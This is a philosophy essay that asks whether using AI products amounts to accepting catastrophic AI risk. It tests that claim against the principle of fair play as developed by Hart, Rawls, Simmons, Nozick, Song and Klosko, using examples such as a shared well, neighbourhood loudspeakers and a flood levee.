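# Does using AI products mean accepting the risks of AI? Benefit acceptance and the principle of fair play

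## The claim that use means acceptance, and the principle of fair play behind it

Some people argue that those who use artificial intelligence (AI) and benefit from it have accepted its dangers too. The everyday version is a retort that someone who drafts every letter with a chatbot is in no position to complain that the company behind it is gambling with their life. A more careful version holds that AI companies do not wrong their users by exposing them to the dangers of AI development, because the dangers came with benefits that the users took.

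The most serious of these dangers is catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause death or loss of control on a global scale, up to human extinction. AI developers themselves acknowledge this risk. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

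The strongest philosophical support for the claim is the principle of fair play, also called the principle of fairness. Under this principle, people who benefit from others' cooperation under shared rules owe it to them to bear a fair share of the burdens. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls gave the principle its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s. Philosophers have mostly used it to explain why citizens ought to obey the law.

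### Four routes from benefit to acceptance

Gaining from something is different from accepting its dangers, so the claim that use means acceptance needs a link between the two. At least four links are possible. They are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence and would prove something different.

One argument treats use as consent. A person consents by permitting another to do what would otherwise wrong them, as when a patient signs a form allowing a surgeon to operate. On this view, a person who opens an AI service gives such permission without saying so. Political philosophers have long debated this kind of tacit consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts, John Locke thought that simply being in a country expresses willing submission to its government. David Hume answered in 1752 with the example of a man carried aboard a ship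 while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority merely by declining to jump into the sea. More recently, Peter Steinberger has argued that ordinary acts such as calling the fire department or using a public library amount to active participation in the state, and that consent in this broad sense is enough. His examples are closer to the AI case than Locke's, since people choose to do these things.

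Still, consent must be signaled in some way. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, grants that taking a benefit sometimes signals consent, for instance when a notice at the gate reads "enter at your own risk". In other settings it plainly does not. A passenger who walks past the ticket machine and boards an open train without paying has given fairly good evidence that she does not agree to pay. For AI, the argument from consent therefore depends on whether anything in the service works like the notice, and on what users understand by it.

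The fair-play argument does not depend on any sign of agreement from the user. It bases the user's obligation on the benefits they take and on what other people gave up to provide them. If danger is one of the burdens of producing AI services, a user who takes the benefits may owe it to those people to bear part of the danger.

Someone could also see the benefits as compensation for the risk. Workers on high scaffolding often earn more than workers on the ground, and many people think the extra wage makes the danger fair. AI users get quicker work and cheap advice, and if these gains outweigh the chance of disaster, users are better off overall. This reasoning depends only on the balance of gains and losses, so it extends easily to people who never chose anything. But people can be compensated for a harm without having accepted it. If a driver dents a parked car and leaves the owner twice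 the cost of the repair, the owner has been compensated but hasn't accepted the dent. To the extent that the extra wage makes the danger of scaffolding fair, it does so partly because the worker agreed to take the job.

The last argument is that people who benefit from something lose the right to complain about it, which is close to what the everyday retort expresses. A man who flies every week and then protests about airport noise will hear that he is in no position to object. That reply concerns his right to complain and leaves open whether the noise is wrong. A neighbour who never flies can make the same protest without getting that reply. If this argument worked for AI, users would lose the right to complain, but the companies' conduct would be no more or less wrong.

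The principle of fair play would give other people a right against the user, which is a stronger result than showing that the user is a hypocrite. Unlike consent, it can also apply to people who never agreed to anything. A. John Simmons (1979) adds in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that people do not validly consent if they don't know the moral consequences of consenting, but they can accept benefits, and incur a duty by doing so, without having thought about duties at all. Most users of AI have presumably given no thought to what they owe anyone for it. This defeats an appeal to consent but weakens an appeal to fair play much less.

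### Excludable goods and public goods

Whether someone has accepted a benefit depends a lot on how it reached them. An excludable good, such as a subscription, is a benefit that a provider can withhold from a person who does not want it or will not pay. A public (or non-excludable) good reaches everyone in a population if it reaches anyone. National defence is the usual example, because an army cannot guard a city without also guarding residents who do not want an army.

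Public goods make it easy to free ride, which means taking the benefit of a cooperative scheme without bearing a share of its burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases of contribution from cases of constraint. Building a sea wall, for example, takes money and labour from the people who live behind it, while saving water in a drought requires people to use less.

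Simmons makes a finer distinction, based on how hard a benefit is to avoid. He calls a benefit "readily available" if a person can avoid it without inconvenience, and "open" if avoiding it would mean changing how one lives. Police patrols provide an open benefit, since a resident who didn't want their protection would have to move away. A special watch on a house while its owner is on holiday is a readily available benefit, because only those who ask for it get it.

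A person can receive a benefit without wanting it, but accepting it means taking it willingly and knowingly. In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons gives the example of a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that makes him stronger and cleverer. The man has certainly benefited, but it would be a misuse of language to say that he accepted anything. People usually accept the readily available goods they receive, because they have to go and get them. They often receive open goods without accepting them, although Simmons allows that someone can accept an open good by taking it willingly, understanding where it comes from and believing that it is worth the burdens that come with it.

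AI provides benefits of both kinds. A chatbot subscription is excludable and readily available, and the subscriber took steps to get it. Patients who take a drug that chemists found sooner with the help of AI may not know that AI played a part. The claim that use means acceptance is most plausible for the subscriber and weakens as the benefit becomes harder to notice or avoid.

Catastrophic AI risk is non-excludable, like national defence. If it falls on anyone, it falls on everyone, and cancelling a subscription does not remove it. So even subscribers had a choice only about the benefit. Anyone who says that the danger came with the benefit has to explain how the two are connected, since subscribers would have faced the danger anyway.

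### Hart's right and Rawls's duty

Hart stated the principle of fair play in his 1955 essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?". According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Hart held that to have a right is to have a justification for limiting another person's freedom. He distinguished general rights, which everyone holds, such as the right not to be murdered, from special rights, which arise from dealings between particular people. A promise, for example, gives the person who receives it a right against the person who made it.

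Hart thought that special rights could come from a source besides promises and consent, which he called "mutuality of restrictions", and that philosophers had wrongly tried to reduce it to those two. When people carry on a joint enterprise under rules, they give up some liberty by following them. Those who have followed the rules when required then have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". Officials may enforce the rules, but the moral obligation to obey is owed to the other members. Hart held that interfering with someone's freedom in this way is justified because it is fair, even if that person never promised anything.

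Hart's wording requires only that a person has benefited. Rawls set a stricter condition in his 1964 essay "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play". He described a scheme of social cooperation that is just and benefits all its members, but produces its advantages only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. Cooperating requires each person to make some sacrifice or give up some liberty, and a person who knows that the others will do their part can gain without doing his own. Rawls held that in these circumstances a person who has *accepted* the benefits has a duty of fair play to do his part. Simmons observes that this changes the condition from mere benefit to positive acceptance, so the principle applies to fewer people.

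Rawls restated the principle in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 and kept the wording in the revised edition (Rawls 1999). A person must do his part under the rules of an institution on two conditions: the institution is just, and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or "taken advantage of the opportunities it offers" to further his own interests. The second half of the latter condition seems to support the AI argument especially well, since a freelance translator who doubles her output with AI has used an opportunity to further her interests.

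But Rawls limited the principle in ways that count against the same defender. A person cannot acquire an obligation of fairness to an intolerably unjust institution, whatever that person has voluntarily done. Rawls also stopped using the principle to explain why ordinary citizens should obey the law, because it is not clear, he wrote, what the binding act would be or who has performed it. He thought the principle binds people who hold public office and people in a better position than most who have advanced their aims within the system, though others hoped it would bind whole populations. Anyone who wants to extend it from keen users of AI to humanity at large will have the same difficulty identifying a binding act and who performed it.

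### The conditions of fair play

Tosi breaks Rawls's later wording of the principle into separate conditions and adds one that Rawls's earlier discussion makes clearer, for a total of five. On this account, a duty of fair play exists if and only if all five conditions hold.

- *Rules.* The scheme has rules that define each person's part. People treat the rules as requirements, so that breaking one is a ground for criticism, and they recognise that the rules exist.
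- *A just scheme.* The scheme respects the duties of justice that people have anyway, and it distributes its benefits and burdens fairly among its members. Most defenders of fair play ask for reasonable fairness here and tolerate some imperfection.
- *Accepted benefits.* The person takes the benefits voluntarily. For Tosi this is a state of mind: the person is glad to have the benefits and knows of the scheme's rules.
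- *Real benefits.* What the person gets is actually good for them and is worth the cost of following the rules. People who disagree about what makes a life go well will disagree about when this is so.
- *Sacrifice by those who cooperate.* The members incur costs or give up some liberty. If nobody gave anything up, a person who takes the benefits and returns nothing may be ungrateful, but there is no debt of fairness to repay.

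Benefit alone therefore creates no obligation. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that he violates no obligation when he walks past a street musician without paying, even if he has stopped to listen. Tosi agrees, and adds that life is full of pleasant side effects of what other people do, which we may enjoy for free. Later disputes are mostly about the acceptance condition. Robert Nozick's objection to fair play concerns benefits that nobody asked for, and George Klosko, in reply, tries to drop the acceptance condition for indispensable goods.

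Some of the conditions are disputed. Simmons sees no good reason to insist on rules, since an enterprise might distribute its burdens fairly without writing anything down beforehand. Tosi makes the rules central and defends this by comparing fair play with consent. A contract's terms specify what the parties owe, and a signature or some other sign commits them. In fair play, the rules of the scheme specify what a person owes, and accepting the benefits commits the person to it. Someone who has accepted the benefits therefore may not substitute something else of equal value, just as someone who has promised to mow a lawn may not deliver firewood instead.

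Tosi seems to have the stronger position here, at least for the AI argument. Perhaps a small group of friends can tell without rules what each of them should do. But a user who is told that he owes "a share of the burdens" of AI is entitled to ask which burdens, how large a share, and who decided, and these questions have no answer without something like a rule.

Simmons also questions the requirement that a scheme be just. Members of a criminal gang seem able to treat one another unfairly when they divide the work and the loot, which suggests that fair play can apply within an unjust scheme. Tosi replies that consent raises the same puzzle. A hired killer who has taken the money should still refuse to kill, but it is unclear whether his employer then has no moral complaint or has one that the duty not to murder easily outweighs. Simmons likewise says that a scheme's injustice is a strong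 reason to oppose it, and that this reason grows with the injustice and can override what the members owe each other. So a defender of the AI argument gains little by dropping the justice condition. If AI development does a serious injustice to people outside it, whatever its members owe one another will have to be weighed against that injustice.

### The well and the fifth neighbour

An example adapted from Simmons shows how much a person can come to owe under the principle. Five households live on a street with bad tap water. Neighbours from four of them dig a well, which takes 40 days of labour, ten from each, and they adopt a rule that anyone who draws water takes on an equal share of the work. The fifth neighbour voted against the well and did none of the digging. Once it is finished, he still opposes it, but he comes every evening to fill a bucket.

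All five conditions hold. There is a fair rule. The fifth neighbour goes out of his way to get the water and knows how it got there. Clean water is worth more to him than the work the rule requires, and each of the others gave up ten days.

With five people drawing water, an equal share of the work is 40 ÷ 5 = 8 days, so the fifth neighbour owes eight days. The digging is over, so he will have to do other work that the rule allows, such as cleaning the shaft and mending the pump. The other four have each worked ten days, two more than their share. If the group credits his labour evenly, two days to each of them, everyone will have contributed eight days.

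Shares need not be equal. Simmons suggests that a fair share of the burdens is proportional to the benefits received, so those who benefit most from a scheme owe the most. Suppose the rule followed this idea and the fifth neighbour drew half as much water as each of the others. There would then be four and a half shares instead of five, so a full share would be about 8.9 days and he would owe about 4.4.

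The fifth neighbour owes this work to the four people who dug. Simmons says the duty is owed to all the other participants in the scheme. Rawls agrees that such obligations are owed to definite individuals, those who cooperate to keep the arrangement going. Under this principle, the fifth neighbour owes nothing to the town council or to the shop that sold the shovels. On Hart's view of rights, the four also control the duty because they hold the right, so they could release him from it.

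In Simmons's original version, a man named Jones draws the water while shouting that he will never consent to share the burdens of such a stupid scheme. Jones clearly hasn't consented, but Simmons thinks that he still has an obligation, and that it comes from fair play rather than consent.

It matters that the rule covers newcomers. Simmons's own version has no such rule, so Jones had no way to join the scheme, and Tosi therefore denies that he breaks a duty of fair play. Jones may owe compensation for taking what belongs to others, but that is a different debt. Similarly, someone who takes water from a well that its sole owner dug herself may have to pay her, but there are no cooperators for him to treat unfairly. At first glance, a customer's relation to an AI company looks more like the case of the single owner than like the street with the shared well.

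The fifth neighbour's bucketful makes no difference to anyone's supply, and in Simmons's telling Jones knows that the water will never be missed. Simmons holds that this does not excuse him. The philosopher M. B. E. Smith had argued in 1973 that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it denies someone else a benefit. Simmons answers with a town that forbids watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water theirs without affecting it. A resident who waters his lawn while his neighbours hold back harms nobody, but he takes advantage of people who are acting in good faith. *Public goods and fairness* (2008) likewise holds that free riding, where it is wrong, is wrong because it is unfair. On Tosi's account, the free rider claims a greater liberty than the other members have, whether or not anybody loses by it.

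This part of the principle helps the defender of the AI argument. One person's attitude to catastrophic AI risk has almost no effect on the size of the risk or the quality of anyone's chatbot. If a breach of fair play required harm, users could answer that their refusal to put up with the danger does not harm the others. They cannot answer that way if the wrong is claiming an exemption.

### The argument about AI

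To apply the principle, the defender needs a scheme whose members give something up. The best candidate is a broad scheme that includes the people whose writing developers use to train their models, the workers who rate the models' answers, the companies that hold a product back to test it, and the public that lives with the danger while the technology improves. All of them put up with something, and AI services are the result. On this view, a user who enjoys those services but insists that nobody may expose him to the danger wants the benefits of the scheme without his share of the burdens.

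The analogy is awkward here because the fifth neighbour can avoid the digging, whereas no one can avoid being exposed to a global catastrophe. Users bear that exposure whatever they think they owe, so bearing it cannot be the duty they might shirk. If they owe anything, it must be to tolerate the exposure, which means not treating it as a wrong and not demanding that it stop.

The argument also needs two steps that neither Hart nor Rawls supplies. The first is to show that people can owe each other toleration of a danger as well as a share of the work. In the well example, the burden was labour. If the digging had weakened the ground under all five houses, it would take a further argument to show that the fifth neighbour owed it to the others to live with the cracks. The second is to show that this duty limits what users can say against the companies that create the danger. Users would owe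 their toleration to fellow members of the scheme, and it does not immediately follow that they have no complaint against the companies. With both steps added, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who accepts the benefits of a just cooperative scheme owes the others who cooperate a fair share of its burdens.
2. The development and use of AI services form a cooperative scheme, with rules and with sacrifices by those who take part.
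3. This scheme is at least reasonably just.
4. People who use AI services accept its benefits willingly and knowingly, and the benefits are worth the burdens to them.
5. Exposure to catastrophic AI risk is one of the burdens of the scheme, and each user's exposure is no more than a fair share.
6. So people who use AI services owe it to the others who cooperate to tolerate that exposure (from 1 to 5).
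7. Someone who owes it to others to tolerate a risk has accepted the risk, and has no complaint against those who create it.
8. So people who use AI services have accepted catastrophic AI risk (from 6 and 7).
9. Nearly everyone either uses AI services or benefits from them in a way that counts as much as use.
10. So nearly everyone has accepted catastrophic AI risk (from 8 and 9).

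## Nozick's objection to benefits that nobody asked for

The fourth step of this argument is that users accept the benefits of AI willingly and knowingly. A defender of the argument would not need this step if merely receiving a benefit created a duty, as Hart's wording suggests. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle of fair play on this point in 1974. *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy* (Tosi 2015) sorts later defenders of the principle by how they answer him.

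In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick holds that a group has only the rights its members bring to it as individuals. The principle of fair play looks like a counterexample, because people who set up a scheme seem to gain a right over outsiders that none of them had before. If they could also enforce that right, a government could rule people who had never consented to it.

Nozick therefore attacks enforcement separately. Hart thought that if a person owes it to you to do something, you may force him to do it. Nozick replies that having the right to force someone to do something is different from being owed it. If I release you from your duty not to force me to wash your car, you may force me to wash it, but I still don't owe you a clean car. So even if users of AI owed it to somebody to put up with a danger, we would need a further argument to show that anyone may impose the danger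 on them.

### The loudspeakers and the books

Nozick's best-known case concerns a neighbourhood with 364 adults besides you. Some of them find a public address system and decide to use it for entertainment. They post a list that assigns each adult, including you, one day. On your day you are supposed to play records, read news bulletins and tell funny stories, though you can easily swap with someone. Your day comes after the others have taken their turns for 138 days. By then you have sometimes opened your window to listen, enjoyed some of the music and laughed at a story or two.

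In a passage that Simmons quotes at length, Nozick says you are "surely not" obligated to give up the day. You may have known from the start that 364 days of other people's entertainment would not be worth one day of your time, and that you would rather have no broadcasts and keep your day.

Nozick suggests amending the principle to require that the benefits to a person outweigh the burden of doing his share, but he doesn't think this is enough. The broadcasts might be barely worth a day of your time, while your neighbours value them much more. It then seems odd that you should do as much for the scheme as someone who loves the broadcasts.

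Nozick's other cases do not depend on the benefit being small. In one, people thrust books into strangers' houses and then demand payment. Suppose a book arrives with a bill for $12, and you would happily have paid $20 for it. You would be $8 better off after paying, but you don't seem to owe anything. The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Nozick's general rule that you may not "give me something, for example a book, and then grab money from me", even if I have nothing better to spend the money on. Nozick adds that a group may not do this either. He also asks whether, if you won't join a scheme to sweep your street, you must "imagine dirt as you traverse the street".

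The argument behind these cases runs as follows.

1. If the principle of fair play is true, anyone who benefits from a scheme in which others have made sacrifices owes them a share of the burdens.
2. People can set up such a scheme and deliver its benefits to others without asking them.
3. So if the principle is true, people can put others in their debt whenever they like.
4. Nobody has that power over others.
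5. So the principle is false.

Nozick concludes that a person has to do his part in a scheme only if he has consented to its rules. Most of his critics answer by rewriting step 1 so that fewer beneficiaries owe anything. Klosko instead denies step 4 for goods that nobody can do without.

### A small benefit

The replies are easier to compare if we apply them to the same people. Suppose the neighbours also transmit their programmes by radio, with much better sound. One woman hears the loudspeakers by accident on her way home. A man opens his window to listen. Another neighbour buys a better receiver to follow every programme in her kitchen. All three enjoy what they hear and know that their neighbours take turns producing it.

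Simmons suspects that Nozick's case is convincing largely because the entertainment is worth so little. He also thinks that people who benefit more should carry more of the burden. A half-hearted listener might then owe an hour of broadcasting while the enthusiasts owe a day and a half each, and he says an hour doesn't sound so outrageous. Tosi's condition that the benefits be worth the burden of following the rules also answers the worry that people would owe too much for what they get.

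These points change how much listeners would owe for the broadcasts, but they don't help with the book, which was worth more than its bill. A rule based only on gains would also treat the listeners wrongly. If the woman on her way home loves the music, she may gain more from it than the man at the window does, and the rule would then require her to contribute more than him, even though all she did was walk down her own street.

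### Bystanders and participants

Another reply is that duties of fair play hold among people who take part in a practice, and Nozick's listener merely hears the result. Nora Bell answered him along these lines in 1978, and Richard Dagger defends a similar view in *Civic Virtues* (1997). Simmons likewise calls the listener an "innocent bystander" whose neighbours have built a scheme around him. In his example, a scheme greatly increases your income, and you start sending your friends expensive presents. Your friends benefit from the scheme, but it would be absurd to tell them they must now do a share of its work.

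This reply needs an account of what makes somebody a participant. Living in the neighbourhood can't be enough, or Nozick's listener would be one. Simmons considers two ways of becoming one. A person might pledge support or tacitly agree to the rules, or might play some active role once the scheme is running. He then objects on Nozick's behalf that if people become participants only by undertaking to do their part, their duty comes from that undertaking, and the principle of fair play adds nothing to consent.

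The woman on her way home is clearly a bystander. But the man at the window and the neighbour with the receiver have never run a programme or promised to run one. If only contributors count as participants, neither of them is one, and fair play cannot apply to people who take benefits without contributing, even though Hart and Rawls meant the principle for such people.

Simmons's solution is that a person becomes a participant by accepting the scheme's benefits. In his example, Jones joins the well scheme in this sense when he carries the water home, even though he refuses to agree to anything.

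### Simmons's test of acceptance

The distinction between receiving and accepting a benefit lets Simmons agree with Nozick about the books without giving up the principle. People who find books in their halls have received a benefit but haven't accepted one, so they owe nothing. Simmons complains that Nozick completely overlooks this distinction. That is a little harsh, since *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes the principle as one on which "acceptance of benefits" is enough to bind a person. But Nozick's examples hardly involve acceptance, because people get the books and the clean street whether or not they want them.

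Simmons holds that a person accepts a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding or by taking it "willingly and knowingly". The second way matters most for public goods, which people usually get without trying. A person who takes a public good in this way knows that it comes from a cooperative scheme, doesn't regard it as forced on her, and would rather have it with its burdens than go without.

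The neighbour with the receiver passes this test easily, because she made an effort to get the programmes. She paid the shop for her receiver, but the people who gave up their days got nothing from her. The woman on her way home has usually accepted nothing. But if she would gladly work one day a year for the broadcasts, she has accepted them on Simmons's account, even if she never did anything to hear them.

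The man at the window is harder to classify. Simmons treats the loudspeakers as an open benefit, since a person could avoid them only by staying indoors with the windows closed, and he concludes that people merely receive such benefits rather than accept them. That seems right for someone who opens the window to let in some air. But Nozick's listener opens it to listen, which looks like trying to get a benefit and succeeding, one of Simmons's two ways of accepting a benefit. He doesn't accept the broadcasts in the other way, because he thinks they aren't worth a day of his time.

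The man resembles Jones, whose low opinion of the well did not excuse him. But Jones could have left the well alone, while the man must shut himself in to escape the loudspeakers. That would excuse him if he had wanted air, but he wanted the music. If he owes anything, Simmons's idea of proportional burdens would require little of him, perhaps the hour of broadcasting. Under Tosi's conditions he would owe nothing, because the rule requires a whole day and the broadcasts aren't worth that much to him.

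### Why few people pass the test

Simmons admits that his version of the principle clashes with some ordinary judgments about free riding. He imagines a scheme in which residents tidy their neighbourhood at weekends. A tenant named Willie loves the result but says openly that he would rather have an ugly neighbourhood than give up his free time to join in. Many people would call him a free rider, since he enjoys the same surroundings as everyone else without helping. But on Simmons's version of the principle, Willie hasn't accepted the benefit, because he doesn't think it is worth the time.

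Simmons argues that Willie is not a free rider by comparing him with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood eight hours a day and enjoys it just as much. It would be laughable for the residents to demand that Sam pull weeds, even if they had named him an honorary member. Simmons sees no important difference between the two men and concludes that the ordinary judgment about Willie is mistaken. The comparison is strong, but a defender of the residents could reply that Willie lives there and has the full privileges of membership. If he uses those privileges, for instance by voting on what to plant, he looks less like Sam.

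Under the same test, most citizens have no duty of fair play to their state. Simmons argues that many people barely notice the benefits of government, and others think the benefits don't justify the taxes, military service and restrictive laws. Many also think they buy these benefits from a central authority with their taxes, rather than receiving them through their fellow citizens' cooperation. He concludes that fair play can at best explain the obligations of "a very few citizens in a very few actual states", and allows that Nozick may have wanted this result. The principle still applies to goods like the well, but for most public goods it doesn't establish the obligations that Hart hoped it would.

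### The participant who never thinks about obligation

Dagger argues that there is a middle case between deliberately accepting a benefit and passively receiving it. Some people take an active part in a cooperative practice without ever thinking about obligation. For example, a member of a community garden might borrow the shared tools and turn up on watering days without ever asking himself whether the garden is worth his time. If the others asked him to take a turn with the composting, he could hardly claim to be an innocent bystander.

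Simmons can agree with Dagger about the tools, because the gardener fetched them and Simmons doesn't think a person must have duties in mind to accept a benefit. They disagree about open benefits. A citizen may vote, serve on juries and use the courts without having any view about whether police patrols are worth their cost. Simmons's standard requires such a view, so the citizen hasn't accepted the patrols. Dagger thinks the citizen's active part in the practice can count as acceptance even though he has never reflected on it.

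Dagger seems right that people can commit themselves to a scheme by what they do as well as by what they think. But taking part in some of a scheme's activities doesn't show a willingness to bear every burden it might impose. The gardener who waters the beds may be unwilling to help the others pay for a greenhouse.

### Wanting a good at its price

In *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance*, the philosopher Edward Song (2023) tries to make the acceptance condition clearer and less restrictive by reducing willing acceptance to a single question: "Do you want this good at this price?" A resident may want safer streets, but not if she has to join a night patrol every month. Her acceptance depends on her attitude once she has weighed everything, which Song, borrowing from Calvin Normore, also calls "an inward readiness". A person can presumably be ready to contribute to something without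 having thought about it, so Dagger's gardener might count as accepting the garden if he would say yes when asked.

In *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Song (2012) also argues that Simmons needs only one of his two routes, because anyone who tries to get a benefit already takes it willingly and knowingly. The example of the man at the window suggests otherwise, and so does one of Song's own examples. Parents take shifts, ten at a time, running a daycare cooperative in a park. One mother drops off her children every morning but never takes a shift. Song finds it obvious that she has willingly accepted the benefit, because she goes out of her way to get it.

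But her behaviour shows only that she wants daycare for nothing. If the other parents made her choose between working shifts and staying away, she might stay away. The answer to Song's question would then be no, even though she had been free riding. It seems that taking something she could easily have left alone is enough to obligate her, whatever she would have agreed to do in return. Simmons therefore has good reason to keep both routes.

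The two routes face different difficulties when applied to AI. A user may want a chatbot for its monthly fee but not if she must also tolerate a risk of catastrophe, in which case she hasn't accepted it on those terms. If instead she is bound because she took something she could have declined, that applies to the chatbot but not to the danger, which she had no way to avoid.

### Bad reasons for refusing

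A test based on attitudes may seem too easy on people with bad attitudes. Song describes a woman whose neighbours have started a night patrol against burglars. She suspects that the patrol exists but doesn't know, because she leaves the notices on her door unread in case they oblige her to join. Song answers that ignorance doesn't excuse a person who is to blame for it, just as someone who recklessly flings a door open can't plead that he didn't know anyone was behind it.

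Sincere but irrational refusals are more difficult, and Song's view of them has changed. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a racist who rejects a scheme because black and white members receive the same terms. In 2012 Song held that if the racist sincerely doesn't want the benefits on those terms, he has no duty of fairness, just as a person who refuses a contract for terrible reasons has still refused it. By 2023 he allowed that the racist may have such a duty if he is to blame for his belief. The later view is more comfortable, but it fits less well with the comparison to consent, since someone who refuses a contract for blameworthy reasons still hasn't agreed to it.

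Other critics deny that acceptance is necessary. Garrett Cullity describes a lake where every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting the water and to help look after it. The remaining fisherman says he didn't ask for a cleaner lake and is simply going on as before. His refusal seems unfair even though he has accepted nothing. Song suspects we judge him harshly because we don't believe him, since any fisherman would want clean water. His continued polluting probably also matters, because it gives the others a complaint against him whether or not he has accepted anything.

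Song changes the story to make the refusal sincere. A village can clean its only lake with a filter that uses the lining of cows' stomachs, and the villagers spend one day a month slaughtering the animals. A vegetarian among them finds this so abhorrent that she would rather drink the polluted water, but she can no longer get any. She benefits from the filter in an obvious sense, but her refusal to help doesn't seem unfair.

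Song then argues that nobody can say whether the vegetarian benefits overall without asking what she wants, because there is no neutral way to weigh her health against her horror at the killing. On his view, people who drop the acceptance condition have to rely on it again to explain what a benefit is. This goes further than his case requires, since he could say just that she has better water and hasn't accepted it. He begins by allowing that people can benefit from a scheme and still owe it nothing, but he ends by saying that a person has benefited only if she wanted the benefit despite its burdens.

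### How many people accept public goods

If acceptance is an attitude, surveys might show how common it is. Song uses them to argue that Simmons was too pessimistic about citizens. In data from 1972 to 2006 from the General Social Survey, an American poll, 95.7% of respondents called voting very or somewhat important, and 95.1% said the same of jury service. On a seven-point scale of the importance of paying taxes, 91.4% chose one of the top three points. Song infers that most Americans willingly accept what their state provides, and that the remaining 5% or so have no political duty of this kind.

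These figures count against the idea that almost nobody values the system enough to support it. But they don't directly answer Song's question about whether people want a good at its price. Someone can think it important to pay taxes because the law requires it, or because evasion is dishonest, and still believe the taxes are too high for what they buy. Song also considers the worry that people tell pollsters what sounds respectable, since far fewer people vote than say voting matters.

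Tosi leaves open whether acceptance is necessary, and thinks that merely receiving a benefit is sometimes enough. But because he makes the rules central, he holds that someone does not act unfairly by willingly taking what looks like a free gift when nobody has publicised the terms.

Tosi is willing to call a regular public radio listener who ignores every appeal for donations a free rider. But the station has no rule that listeners must contribute, so the listener breaks no duty of fair play. The same would be true of the neighbour with the better receiver if the people running the broadcasts had never posted their list and had only hoped that listeners would volunteer.

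## Klosko's reply about benefits that people cannot do without

Simmons replies to Nozick that people owe nothing for a benefit until they accept it, and that few people accept public goods in Simmons's sense. The political theorist George Klosko drops this requirement for the most important public goods. Like Simmons, Klosko suspects in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987) that Nozick's examples persuade because the goods in them are worth so little. People can easily do without music from a loudspeaker, so it seems wrong to make them give up a day for it. If the neighbours had been taking turns to keep out an armed gang, far fewer readers would agree that someone may enjoy the safety and skip their turn.

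If Klosko is right, a person can owe a share of a scheme's burdens without having accepted any of its benefits. The argument about AI would need a claim like this to cover people who never chose to use AI.

### Three conditions

Klosko calls a good presumptively beneficial if we may assume that anyone needs it for a satisfactory life. He takes the idea from Rawls, who called some goods "primary" because people want them whatever else they want. In 1987 Klosko's short list consisted of physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (Klosko 2004) includes central public health measures. He calls goods that people like but can live well without, such as Nozick's broadcasts, discretionary.

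A public good creates a duty in the people who receive it, whether or not they accept it, if three conditions hold.

- *Worth its cost.* The good is worth what the recipient has to do to help provide it.
- *Presumptively beneficial.* People need the good for a satisfactory life.
- *Fairly distributed.* The scheme divides its benefits and burdens fairly.

Suppose a town of 1,000 households lies beside a river that floods, and a levee would cost $2 million, or $2,000 per household. Everyone needs protection from drowning, and most households would think it worth far more than $2,000. If the town charged only its tenants, the burden would be unfairly distributed. If it charged each household $200,000, the protection might not be worth its cost, since many people would rather move away. A fountain in the town square might be worth an equal charge to every household, but people can do without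 it, so it would not be presumptively beneficial.

Klosko also has a practical reason for wanting such a duty. If enough other households pay for the levee, yours will be safe whether or not you pay. If far too few pay, the levee won't be built and your $2,000 would be wasted. Either way you do better by keeping your money, but if everyone reasons like this, nobody gets a levee. The town could force everyone to pay, but Klosko thinks it would be unjust to force people to pay if they had no obligation to contribute.

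The town's need for money doesn't show that anyone has a duty to pay. People normally have a right to decide for themselves whether to take on the burdens of a scheme. Klosko further claims that this liberty gives way when the scheme provides a good that is indispensable to everyone in the community.

Klosko doesn't fully agree with Nozick about trivial goods, either. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, quotes a passage from Klosko's 1992 book which says that someone who listens to the broadcasts regularly would be wrong to contribute nothing. But because the broadcasts are discretionary, she decides how much she owes, and Klosko agrees with Nozick that she needn't give up the day her neighbours assigned her.

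### Receiving a good and agreeing to it in imagination

In his 2014 paper *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, Klosko develops the theory through a series of cases. In one of these, National Defense, Adam lives in a country whose citizens take on some burden to defend it. He gets their protection whether or not he seeks it, and it isn't clear how he could seek it.

Klosko asks what Adam would do if he had to choose between protection at the going price and no protection. In almost all circumstances Adam would choose protection, because it would be irrational not to. This sounds like an appeal to hypothetical consent. A well-known objection to such appeals is that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", as Ronald Dworkin puts it in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

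Klosko avoids the objection by basing Adam's duty on the protection he actually gets. The imagined choice is only evidence that the protection is worth the burden to him. If the army left Adam's island undefended, he would still have chosen to accept that burden in return for protection, but he would owe nothing.

The evidence can also be misleading. Klosko calls these goods *presumptively* beneficial because a particular person may not need them. If Adam doesn't need them, he can escape the duty, but he has to explain how he differs from the people who do.

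### Roads, museums and other discretionary goods

Governments supply many discretionary goods, such as motorways, that people could live acceptable lives without. On the three conditions alone, people would have no duty to help pay for them. Klosko extends the duty to some of these goods with what he calls the indirect argument. An army can't defend a country without roads, bridges and harbours, and a modern army also needs advanced industry and scientific education. If a country needs a particular package of discretionary goods to supply an indispensable one, people who have a duty to contribute to the indispensable good also have a duty to contribute to the package.

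People will disagree about what belongs in the package. Klosko would settle these disagreements through acceptably fair democratic procedures, as long as strong reasonable arguments can support the outcome.

The argument doesn't justify everything that governments provide. Klosko doubts that fairness requires people to pay for opera houses and museums they never visit, since these aren't necessary for defence or law and order and can charge for admission. Welfare payments benefit everyone to the extent that they keep the peace, but most go well beyond what that requires. He justifies these by other principles, including a duty to help people in severe need.

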